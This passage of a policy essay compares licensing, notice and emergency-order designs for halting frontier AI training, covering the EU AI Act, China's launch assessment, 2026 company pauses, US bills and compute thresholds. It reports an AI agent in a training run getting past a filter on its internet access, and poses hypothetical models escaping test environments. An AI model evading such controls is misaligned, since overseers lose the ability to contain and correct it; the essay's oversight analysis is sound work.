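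Whether a request under Article 93 could stop training depends on what the developer is training. If it is a new model that nobody outside the company has used, the article gives the Commission little power to stop it. There is nothing to withdraw or recall, and the power to restrict applies only to "making available on the market", which SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. The Commission could threaten to keep the finished model out of Europe, but that would matter much more to a developer counting on European customers than to one that wanted the model for its own research in California.

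The Commission has a better argument for halting training if the model is already on sale and the developer is training it further. *Article 91* lets the Commission demand documents, and *Article 92* lets it test the model through its programming interface or source code and appoint independent experts to help. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission may request mitigation, which could arguably include suspending the training that creates the danger. A developer would answer that the Act names restriction, withdrawal and recall, and that lawmakers would have added a training halt if they had wanted one. That answer seems stronger when the developer is training a separate successor model than when it is about to release an update to European users.

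The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing training directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go on developing, releasing or using a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The Commission can question a signatory's judgment, but because the code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, a company that breaks its promise does not automatically break the law.

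Article 93 could turn such a promise into an obligation. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the Commission, the Commission may make them binding by formal decision. Those commitments could include suspending a training run. This is probably the firmest route to a mid-training halt under the Act, but it depends on the developer making the offer. Without an offer, the provisions together do not give the Commission a clear power to order a halt.

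### China's gate before launch

China requires some AI services to get clearance before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to cover a general chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the system. Although the rules call the step a filing, in practice it works much like an approval, because officials examine the service and can withhold the registration it needs to launch.

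China's cybersecurity standards committee described the assessment in a technical document in February 2024 and has since turned that document into a national standard. The developer checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. It also asks the model at least 1,000 test questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must pass. Much of the prohibited content concerns politics and social order, including material that might undermine the state. A model could pass these tests and still be very good at hacking, so the assessment is a poor substitute for a test of catastrophic risk.

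China's generative AI rules affect training indirectly. Developers must use lawfully obtained data, and if a sample of that data is bad, they may have to clean the data and retrain the model before launching a service. But Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory needs no clearance under these rules to start a training run of any size or to use the resulting model internally.

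After launch, Chinese officials can order a provider to correct problems and can suspend the service in serious cases. A provider that finds illegal output must stop generating it and fix the model through measures that include further training. The generative AI rules don't let officials stop a training project, but other Chinese security laws and the Communist Party's influence over companies might.

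### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was pausing deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI itself decided which work was "deployment-focused", and therefore how much training the two-week pause covered.

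Anthropic's pause was narrower still. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reported that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. An environment is a set of tasks used in this kind of training, so training on other tasks can continue while some environments are paused.

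OpenAI's September pause was broader, though its exact scope is hard to tell. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer.

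The announcement covered training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a model to get answers. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, OpenAI could have continued the long first phase of training, because a model doesn't use tools in that phase. The press nevertheless took the announcement to mean that OpenAI had paused training its latest models. A regulator's order with the same ambiguity would immediately be open to dispute over what it covered.

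OpenAI said that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that the company itself judges. The September accounts do not establish whether the pause was still in force in early December. On 28 September, Reuters (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision was about release, so it is little evidence of whether training had restarted.

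These pauses show that a large developer can choose to interrupt expensive training, which weakens any claim that a halt is technically impractical. They also happened without a hearing, a rulemaking or a court case. But each pause applied to only one company, whereas the FDA's 2003 halt reached many sponsors at once. OpenAI's discovery in September did not oblige Google or xAI to stop similar training, and a company that pauses alone has to worry about falling behind its competitors.

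The companies also chose who could check their pauses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded outside evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. The September incident occurred eight days after the pledge. Evaluators with access to computing logs could see whether a run had stopped, provided the logs covered all of the company's data centres and rented chips.

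California law offers one limited check on a company that announces a pause but secretly keeps training. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk, and a false claim to have stopped a dangerous run could qualify. The Attorney General would still need to learn that the training had continued. The law's special whistleblower protections cover employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only kept the chips running would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

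## Choosing between a licence, a notice and an emergency order

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume. A legislature that wanted a public agency to make those decisions could choose from three main designs. Under a licence, covered training or release is unlawful until the agency approves it. Under a notice system, the developer files its plans and may begin after a waiting period unless the agency objects, as with an investigational new drug application (IND). Under an emergency order, the activity stays lawful, but the agency can stop it if it finds the activity dangerous.

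| Design | Who must act first | Who has to prove what | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The developer applies | The developer shows that the work meets the standard | The work cannot start |
| Notice | The developer files and waits | The developer supplies evidence, and the agency needs a ground to object, such as missing information | The work starts when the waiting period ends |
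| Emergency order | The agency investigates | The agency shows danger | The work continues |

American drug law uses all three. It requires a licence (approval) before a drug goes on sale and a notice (an investigational new drug application, or IND) before doctors test it in people, and it allows an emergency order to suspend approval if a drug already on sale turns out to be an imminent hazard. An AI statute could likewise use one design for training and another for release.

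A new AI agency would probably start with few staff, so the last column matters a great deal. A shortage of reviewers stops the industry under a licence but leaves developers free to carry on under an emergency power. An administration that dislikes the law could likewise block the industry by approving no licences, or make an emergency power worthless by never using it.

### Three bills in Congress

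U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for frontier models. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

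Under the bill, the energy department would test a model and give the developer a formal report on its risks. The developer would have to cooperate, but it wouldn't have to show that the model is safe, and it could release the model however bad the report was. The bill therefore doesn't create a licence, though it looks like one, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described it as placing "pre-market approvals" inside an energy agency.

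The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish a test, and it leaves open whether a developer still waiting for one counts as taking part. The programme also expires after seven years unless Congress renews it, but the ban on deploying without taking part has no expiry date. Read literally, the bill would then require developers to join a programme that no longer existed.

The programme would mainly produce advice to Congress. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argued that a duty to hand over information, backed by a penalty, was already regulation in practice and would certainly lead to more. The prediction is plausible, since the bill requires a plan for further regulation.

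LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the bill after its referral to committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A draft from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn includes an Energy Department programme with the same name, so the idea may outlast the bill.

In December 2024, a bipartisan group of five senators led by Mitt Romney proposed giving a federal office the power to block the release of an AI model. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office, notify the office in writing and submit the results. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days, and could have prohibited release if it found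 insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

The Romney bill proposed a notice system without a clear waiting period. A sponsor can't give a new drug to anyone during the FDA's 30-day review period, but the bill did not expressly require AI developers to wait out its 90 days. A developer could therefore have given notice and released its model the same day. The office might have closed this gap through regulations on timing, but a developer would have argued that Congress had banned the release only of models the office had already prohibited.

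The definition of a covered model had a similar flaw. It required a model to be "accessible to users in the United States", and a model awaiting its first release usually isn't. A court would probably have rejected a reading that made review before release pointless, but adding "or intended to be" after "accessible" would have avoided the dispute. The bill expired two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

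Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

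Unlike a licence, the ban gives nobody a way to apply for permission. Its nearest equivalent in drug law is the funding clause on heritable changes to embryos, under which the FDA treats an application as never received. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone has good reason to prefer a ban to a licence, since no test result would reassure them enough. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in his own name, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of current development was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

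The ban would be hard to apply to a particular training run. In their first summary, on 3 September, the sponsors defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. By the time they introduced the bill, they had narrowed the first part to AI that "exceeds" people across most domains, according to their release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A model that only equals people would no longer meet that part of the definition. Under either wording, a developer may not know whether a run will produce a banned system until it has measured the result, so the pause, and later the new department's monitoring, would have to stop dangerous runs before then.

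Because the pause lasts until the new department is ready, an administration that opposed AI could prolong it by not hiring anyone, and one that favoured AI could rush out weak rules to end it. The Associated Press gave the bill long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. The midterms have improved them a little, but the sponsors will have to start again in January, and President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

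The main proposals for emergency orders are the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Both would leave frontier development lawful and let officials intervene in defined emergencies.

### The case for a gate

A regulator that waits until after release may find a danger it can no longer remove. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and no government can recall the copies. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado therefore argues that any required evaluation of such models should happen before publication, even though she criticizes how the government shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The modified cells in the gene therapy trials posed a similar problem.

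The argument is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline the evening it received the government's letter. But switching off a hosted model does not stop a working cyberattack that someone has already built with it.

Requiring developers to get permission first also makes them produce evidence. The FDA had safety reports before its 2003 halt because sponsors had to file them as a condition of testing. Companies run trials with several thousand patients largely because they cannot sell most new drugs without them. An agency with only an emergency power has to discover and prove a danger, and the company it wants to stop holds most of the information it needs.

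Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill add that voluntary promises have failed. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office points out in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if it outran their safeguards, and claims that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. That claim overlooks the pauses of August 2026, but the office is right that each company still decides whether its own promise applies.

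The most prominent call for compulsory checks before deployment came from Anthropic, which would itself be subject to them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a government power to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models. He had earlier preferred transparency laws, because rules written too soon might create useless paperwork and miss the real risks, but changed his mind partly because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. He now wanted compulsory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners before they carry passengers.

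The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay is milder than that comparison suggests. It offers a range of options, and in the main one the agency could act only after one of four violations:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
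- an assessment found that the developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. A developer whose paperwork was in order would not need to wait for permission to release a model, so the proposal is closer to an emergency power with compulsory testing than to the FAA's approach. It also covers deployment but not training. OpenAI's own proposal, published eight days earlier, is weaker still because its evaluator cannot block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

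### Delay

Opponents of a gate can cite Amodei, who wrote in the same essay that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline in the US or Europe. He urged regulators to speed up. Such delays matter most to patients with little time, like those waiting for the melanoma trial that stalled in 2003.

But those seven or eight years include the trials, in which doctors recruit patients, treat them and wait for results. The FDA's waiting period before a first trial is only 30 days. The longer figure is therefore better evidence of how much delay it adds to require proof from human trials than of how long a regulator needs to review a filing. AI developers can usually test a model much faster than a drug company can test a drug, although long-term effects on society would take just as long to observe.

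Legal deadlines limit delay less than they appear to. The Romney bill's 90 days would have started only when the office accepted the developer's notice, and an overworked office could have delayed acceptance. The FDA's deadline for answering a sponsor under a clinical hold has the same weakness.

An emergency order also does harm, but later, after people have started to rely on the model. Maldonado notes that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it suddenly went offline in June. She expects cautious customers to split their work between suppliers and to hesitate before relying on the most capable American models. Requiring approval before release would have delayed the benefits of Fable 5, but no hospital would have depended on it yet.

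### Weak tests

Nobody has a reliable test for every danger that would justify refusing a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's proposed system would need does not exist yet, including definitions of its thresholds and institutions to carry out assessments. Anthropic admits that there is no mature network of independent evaluators either. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, thinks testing before deployment is important but insufficient, and wants developers to report harms afterwards too. A poor test could do damage if customers treated a pass as proof of safety.

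One reply is that better tests are more likely to appear once the law requires them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill follows this logic: it would make developers submit to testing for years before Congress decided whether to let anyone block a release. But during those years the department might identify a very dangerous model and have no power under the bill to stop its release.

A notice system modelled on the IND would let the agency object to a filing because it contained too little evidence. That works for drugs because sponsors broadly know what evidence the FDA expects. An AI agency could raise the same objection to almost any filing, which would turn the notice system into a ban. To prevent that, the statute or its regulations would have to list what a complete filing contains.

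### Capture and favouritism

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute expects a vetting agency to end up serving the companies it regulates, a problem known as regulatory capture. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance. The charge has some merit, because compulsory testing would change less for Anthropic than for a new competitor. Anthropic already submits its systems to the US and British government institutes for testing before deployment.

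Anthropic's proposal would exempt developers below certain revenue and research spending thresholds, which would protect small entrants until they grow. It also addresses a less obvious kind of capture, companies shopping around for lenient evaluators. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a pooled fund could pay them. These measures would probably help, but they would not stop large companies from lobbying over what the tests measure.

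Londoño also expects an AI regulator to punish companies that the government dislikes. He thinks the temptation is greater than with drugs because people use AI to produce speech. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to sue for each remedy and letting it act only on the listed violations, whatever its own view of the risk. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could seek fast court review.

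An agency limited to listed violations could not act on a danger that intelligence officials had learned of but the outside evaluator had missed. The Romney bill gave the office more freedom but put weaker checks on it. A developer could get an explanation and a second review, and could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The president appoints both the Secretary and the head of the office, so that appeal would have done little to protect a company the president wanted to punish.

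Removing a requirement for prior approval does not remove the favouritism, as Anthropic's experience in June showed. Londoño accepts this and wants Congress to set clear limits on what the government can do and why. His argument is therefore stronger against a vague power than against a statutory notice system with published grounds and a right of appeal.

### Foreign rivals

A delay in the US could also help developers elsewhere. Maldonado called the June shutdown a gift to Chinese developers of open-weight models, which no American authority can recall. She proposes that the government should have to show, before it restricts a hosted US model, that the dangerous ability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems.

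The Romney bill instead compared a model with what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model. If Anthropic was right that other available models could reproduce the Fable 5 demonstration, Maldonado's rule would have prevented the June order, but the Romney baseline would still have let officials consider the danger.

Maldonado's rule avoids restrictions that achieve nothing, but it lets the least careful developer in the world set the standard for everyone else. The Romney baseline avoids that problem, but it may burden one American company without making anyone safer. An agency could reduce this second problem by applying its decision to every model with the same ability within its jurisdiction.

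Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. That is the right kind of answer to a worldwide risk, but it depends on governments that Congress doesn't control. While the US waits for them, a month's notice gives a foreign competitor much less time to catch up than an open-ended pause does.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

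In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on the results of a required minimum of experiments. They argue that simply copying the drug model would suit frontier AI poorly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks may spread, and many actors contribute to a model over its life.

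It is hard to define what a licence covers once a developer changes the approved model. A tablet's formula stays the same after approval, but a developer can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools a week later. The agency would receive too many applications if every change needed a new licence, but if no change did, the licence would soon stop matching the model in use.

Tests required for an AI licence would give weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than drug trials give about side effects. A large drug trial can estimate how often a side effect occurs because many patients take the same drug, but no one can run thousands of independent trials of a catastrophe. Passing every known test also provides little evidence about a danger that nobody thought to test for.

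The risk of spread makes the FDA's focus on patients a poor model for AI, but it is also a reason to act before release. The drug rule on transferring duties in writing works for a developer and its contractors, but it would work badly for strangers who modify an open-weight model.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation. They think experience with other forms of AI regulation, and better testing, could overcome some of these problems. That favours starting with a notice system, which would give an agency filings to learn from before it had to decide every case.

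### One training run under each design

This example applies each design to training itself. A hypothetical company has ten thousand chips that can perform 10^26 operations in 116 days, and is ready to start on 1 March 2027. On day 60 of the run, its engineers find that the partly trained model can escape from an isolated test environment.

The licence review takes 90 days, the maximum under the Romney bill, and the notice period is 30 days, as it is for an investigational new drug application (IND). Under both, the company must report the escape within seven days, the FDA's deadline for reporting life-threatening reactions. Under the emergency power, the company has fifteen days to report it, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, and the agency then needs three weeks to make its finding.

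| | Licence | Notice | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company files | 1 February | 1 February | No filing |
| Run begins | 3 May | 3 March | 1 March |
| Engineers find the escape | 2 July | 2 May | 30 April |
| Agency receives the report | 9 July | 9 May | 15 May |
| Agency stops the run | 9 July, day 67 | 9 May, day 67 | 5 June, day 96 |
| If the agency never acts | Run never begins | Run ends 27 June | Run ends 25 June |

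An emergency order stops the run with only 20 days left, compared with 49 under a licence or notice. Part of the difference comes from the reporting deadline, which a drafter could easily shorten. With a seven-day deadline, the order would arrive on 28 May, day 88. The rest comes from the time the agency needs to establish danger while training continues. Under a licence or notice, the agency can suspend the run before establishing danger, because the company's filing no longer describes the model accurately.

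The licence takes the company nine weeks and stops the run no earlier than the notice does. Before the run, reviewers could examine only the training plan, the company's security and its earlier models. If they had noticed that the test environment was insecure, the nine weeks would have been worthwhile. Otherwise, a notice would have achieved as much in two days. The case for a licence is stronger for the release of open weights, because reviewers can test the finished model beforehand and an order issued after release can't retrieve the weights.

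The actual bills would treat this run differently. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy might demand information about the model, but the run could finish. The Romney bill would also have let it finish. If the company had then sent its notice on 12 July and the office had accepted it that day, the office would have had until 10 October to complete its review, and the bill did not expressly bar release in the meantime. The Sanders–Casar pause would make the run unlawful from the start, whatever the engineers found on day 60, unless the new department was already operating.

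## Defining the class and finding who is in it

Under any design, the statute has to define the projects it covers, and the agency has to be able to find them. In 2003 the FDA halted trials that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells. It defined that class by the suspected cause of the leukaemia, and it could find the trials because its files already recorded which vector and cells each one used.

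The FDA could wait until it knew what had gone wrong before choosing the features that defined that class. An AI law could work the same way, with a broad rule about who must file and a narrower class for any later halt. The filing rule has to be simple enough for a developer to apply before a training run begins. The class for a halt should match the danger as closely as possible, but regulators can define it only by features that the filings already record.

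### What could take the place of the vector

Most proposals define the class by computing power, because developers plan it before a run and can count it during one. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system for pausing large training runs. They defend computing power as an indirect but objective measure of risk that a regulator can apply before a dangerous ability appears. However, computing power is only loosely linked to harm. More of it generally produces a more capable model, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do and how well their developers guard them. Training cost has the same weakness and also changes with chip prices.

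A measured ability, such as skill at hacking, is much more closely tied to the harm. But a developer can't measure it until the model exists, and Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests miss failures nobody has thought to look for. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified hacking test to sort models. That can work in a voluntary programme, where developers can ask whether a model qualifies, but a developer facing fines or prison needs to be able to work out for itself whether its model is covered.

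The training method is the closest match to the vector. In OpenAI's September incident, a model undergoing reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, got past a filter on its internet access. A regulator could define a class as "reinforcement learning in which the model can send requests to computers outside an isolated test environment", which would name the mechanism without covering other training. The reworked FRONTIER Act may also rely partly on method. According to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues, it would impose new disclosure and audit duties on developers when they let AI systems do much of the work of building the next model, a practice known as recursive self-improvement.

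A class defined by method would be hard to apply because no regulator has files showing which runs use which methods. A developer can also change its method in days, whereas a drug company that changes its vector has to make a new product. A class defined by use would be easier to check for products on sale, but a rule limited to systems that outsiders use would not cover anything a developer does internally.

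Computing power is therefore a sensible test for who must file, but it is a poor way to define which training runs to stop. If each filing also described the training method and the model's access to tools and networks, an agency could halt the dangerous kind of run without halting every large one.

### The definitions in the bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the market price of the computing power. Anthropic's June framework combines model size with a test of the company's finances, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The table compares all three with the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

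| Proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 operations | None for an emergency order. Registration applies to companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | It offers the system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
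| Sanders–Casar pause | More than 10^25 operations | None |
| Anthropic's June framework | "Very large" models | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

Congress is still rewriting its proposals. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier bills: a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The July definitions are still useful drafting examples, but they may not match the revised text.

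The FRONTIER Act's tests for which companies it covers changed before the bill was introduced. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that its predecessor, a discussion draft of 4 June, covered companies with $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model. The July version requires much less revenue but adds a spending test, so it brings in developers that have raised a lot of money and sold little. A company must meet both tests, so one with no revenue could spend $5 billion without having to register. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap by requiring only one of the two.

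Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to a frontier developer of any size. The Secretary could therefore have the power to stop a company that was never required to identify itself.

Two drafting errors in the July text could let developers argue that the bill doesn't cover them. It prints the threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations, though a court would almost certainly read the 26 as an exponent. The more serious error is that the definition of an affiliate covers only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that a parent company owns directly. The bill adds affiliates' money to a developer's when measuring its size, so a developer could try to stay below the thresholds by moving spending into such a subsidiary. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this by covering any entity that controls,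 is controlled by or shares control with another.

### One run measured against the thresholds

Engineers estimate the number of operations in the first phase of training by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of tokens and by 6. A token is a word or part of a word. Parameters are the model's weights. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and those are the active ones. For each token, each active weight takes about two operations to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

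Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

This is just below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If reinforcement learning adds 15 percent, the total rises to 1.035 × 10^26 and crosses it.

To estimate the cost, suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. These are round numbers, and real speeds and prices vary. At those rates, the first phase takes 62.5 million chip-hours and costs $125 million. With 25,000 chips, it would last about 104 days.

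| Point in the run | Operations so far | Cost so far | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 percent of the first phase | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million | Sanders–Casar |
| 81 percent of the first phase | 7.3 × 10^25 | $101 million | Sanders–Casar, AI Kill Switch Act |
| End of the first phase | 9 × 10^25 | $125 million | Sanders–Casar, AI Kill Switch Act |
| End of reinforcement learning | 1.035 × 10^26 | $144 million | All three |

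Whether the AI Kill Switch Act covers a model depends heavily on assumptions about the price and performance of chips. If chips rented for less than $1.60 an hour, or performed more than 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the first phase would cost under $100 million. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine the market price of computing, and that decision alone could determine whether the law covers a model. The bill also doesn't specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price. If officials used the current price, a model could fall outside the law because chips had become cheaper, even though the model was no safer.

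The bills may also count different computing work. The AI Kill Switch Act covers the computing power used to develop a system, which could include failed runs and early experiments. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and later changes to the model, so it probably excludes most of that work. It would probably include the computing power used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, though a developer close to the threshold would have good reason to dispute that. The formula above would not settle the dispute because it describes only the first phase of training.

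### Is a run covered before it finishes?

In the example, the model reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations about three-quarters of the way through reinforcement learning. Until then, the developer could argue that the FRONTIER Act does not apply, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount.

The definition also requires a model to be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". An unfinished model has no customers. The government could argue that the company uses the model by testing it or having it write software, but that argument is weaker for a model that has only been trained.

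Other parts of the bill support reading it to cover models before they are finished. A frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, and the Secretary may suspend a model's "development" as well as its use. Those words would achieve little if the law applied only to finished models, so a court might accept that it covers a training run from the start. But most large companies would already be frontier developers because of their earlier models, so being one would not establish that a company's new model was a frontier model too.

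In the earlier example, engineers found on day 60 that a model could escape its test environment. By then, training had used about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. If the Secretary ordered the company to stop, the company would have a serious argument that the law did not yet cover its model.

The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test excludes a new model in training, unless officials treat it as part of an existing product. A very successful model released in March 2027 would normally stay outside the law until January 2028, because the test is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. Open-weight models might never qualify, because the company must offer the system through an interface, hosted service or something similar, and a downloadable file may not count. The Secretary could close these gaps when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment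 and every year after that.

Congress could avoid most of this argument by defining covered runs by their planned size. The EU already requires developers to notify it when they learn that a model will pass the EU's threshold. An American statute could cover any run "that has used, or that the developer intends or should reasonably expect to use," more than the threshold amount. The law would then apply from the first day of the run, and a developer that decided to extend a smaller run past the threshold would have to file before doing so.

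### How an agency would learn of a run

Registration is the simplest source of information, but the FRONTIER Act, like the New York and Illinois laws, would register companies rather than training runs. Its penalty for developing a frontier model without a current filing would be $10,000 a day, ten times the penalty in those states.

A useful register would record, for each run, the planned number of operations, the start date, the data centres, any earlier model the run builds on, the training method, and the model's access to tools and networks. It would also name a person who can stop the run. The agency could keep these details confidential, and would need to, because a competitor could learn a great deal from them.

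The FRONTIER Act offers other ways to learn about runs. The very largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation with access to their staff and systems. The organisation would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding of adequate safety was no longer valid. If it made no such decision, the 104-day run in the example could begin and end between two reports.

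Cloud companies could help find developers that fail to register. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose "know your customer" checks, like those banks use against money laundering. A provider would verify the identity of any customer using more than a set amount of computing power, record the project's purpose, keep usage logs and report suspicious activity. Banks take these duties seriously partly because the penalties are large. The US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for failures in its checks.

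A cloud company can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but may not know whether the customer is training a model or answering users' questions. An agency could still use the chip-hours to decide which customers to ask. This method does not work when a developer owns its data centres, because the developer would be reporting on itself.

Chip tracking could fill some of that gap. Under the same proposal, each advanced chip would get a unique identifier at the factory, and a secure registry would record its owner, location, declared purpose and every later transfer. An agency could then look for large groups of chips whose owners had registered no training runs. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has taken a small step in this direction by requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

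The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, shows why records are not enough. The company was a major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025, and Commerce did not add the company to its list of restricted firms until 23 November 2026.

Inspectors would have to check that the filings were true. They could compare a developer's declared runs with its computing logs, electricity use and number of chips. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for audits and on-site inspections, but only to check that a company has obeyed an order. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security demand documents and testimony, which could help find an undeclared run if the law already covered the company.

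### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine these checks with controls on the chips themselves. They list ten mechanisms in three groups: technical limits, tracking, and legal controls on making and exporting chips. An international body, partly modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates, would set the rules and check compliance. They do not assume that governments are ready to agree to this or that all the technology exists.

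Offline licensing is the most practical of the technical limits. Each chip can perform a set number of operations, then stops or slows down sharply until its owner obtains a new licence. The owner can load the licence from a physical device, so the system works without an internet connection. During a pause, the authority would refuse new licences. By one estimate, software built into existing chips could support this within about a year, though owners with enough resources might tamper with it or forge licences.

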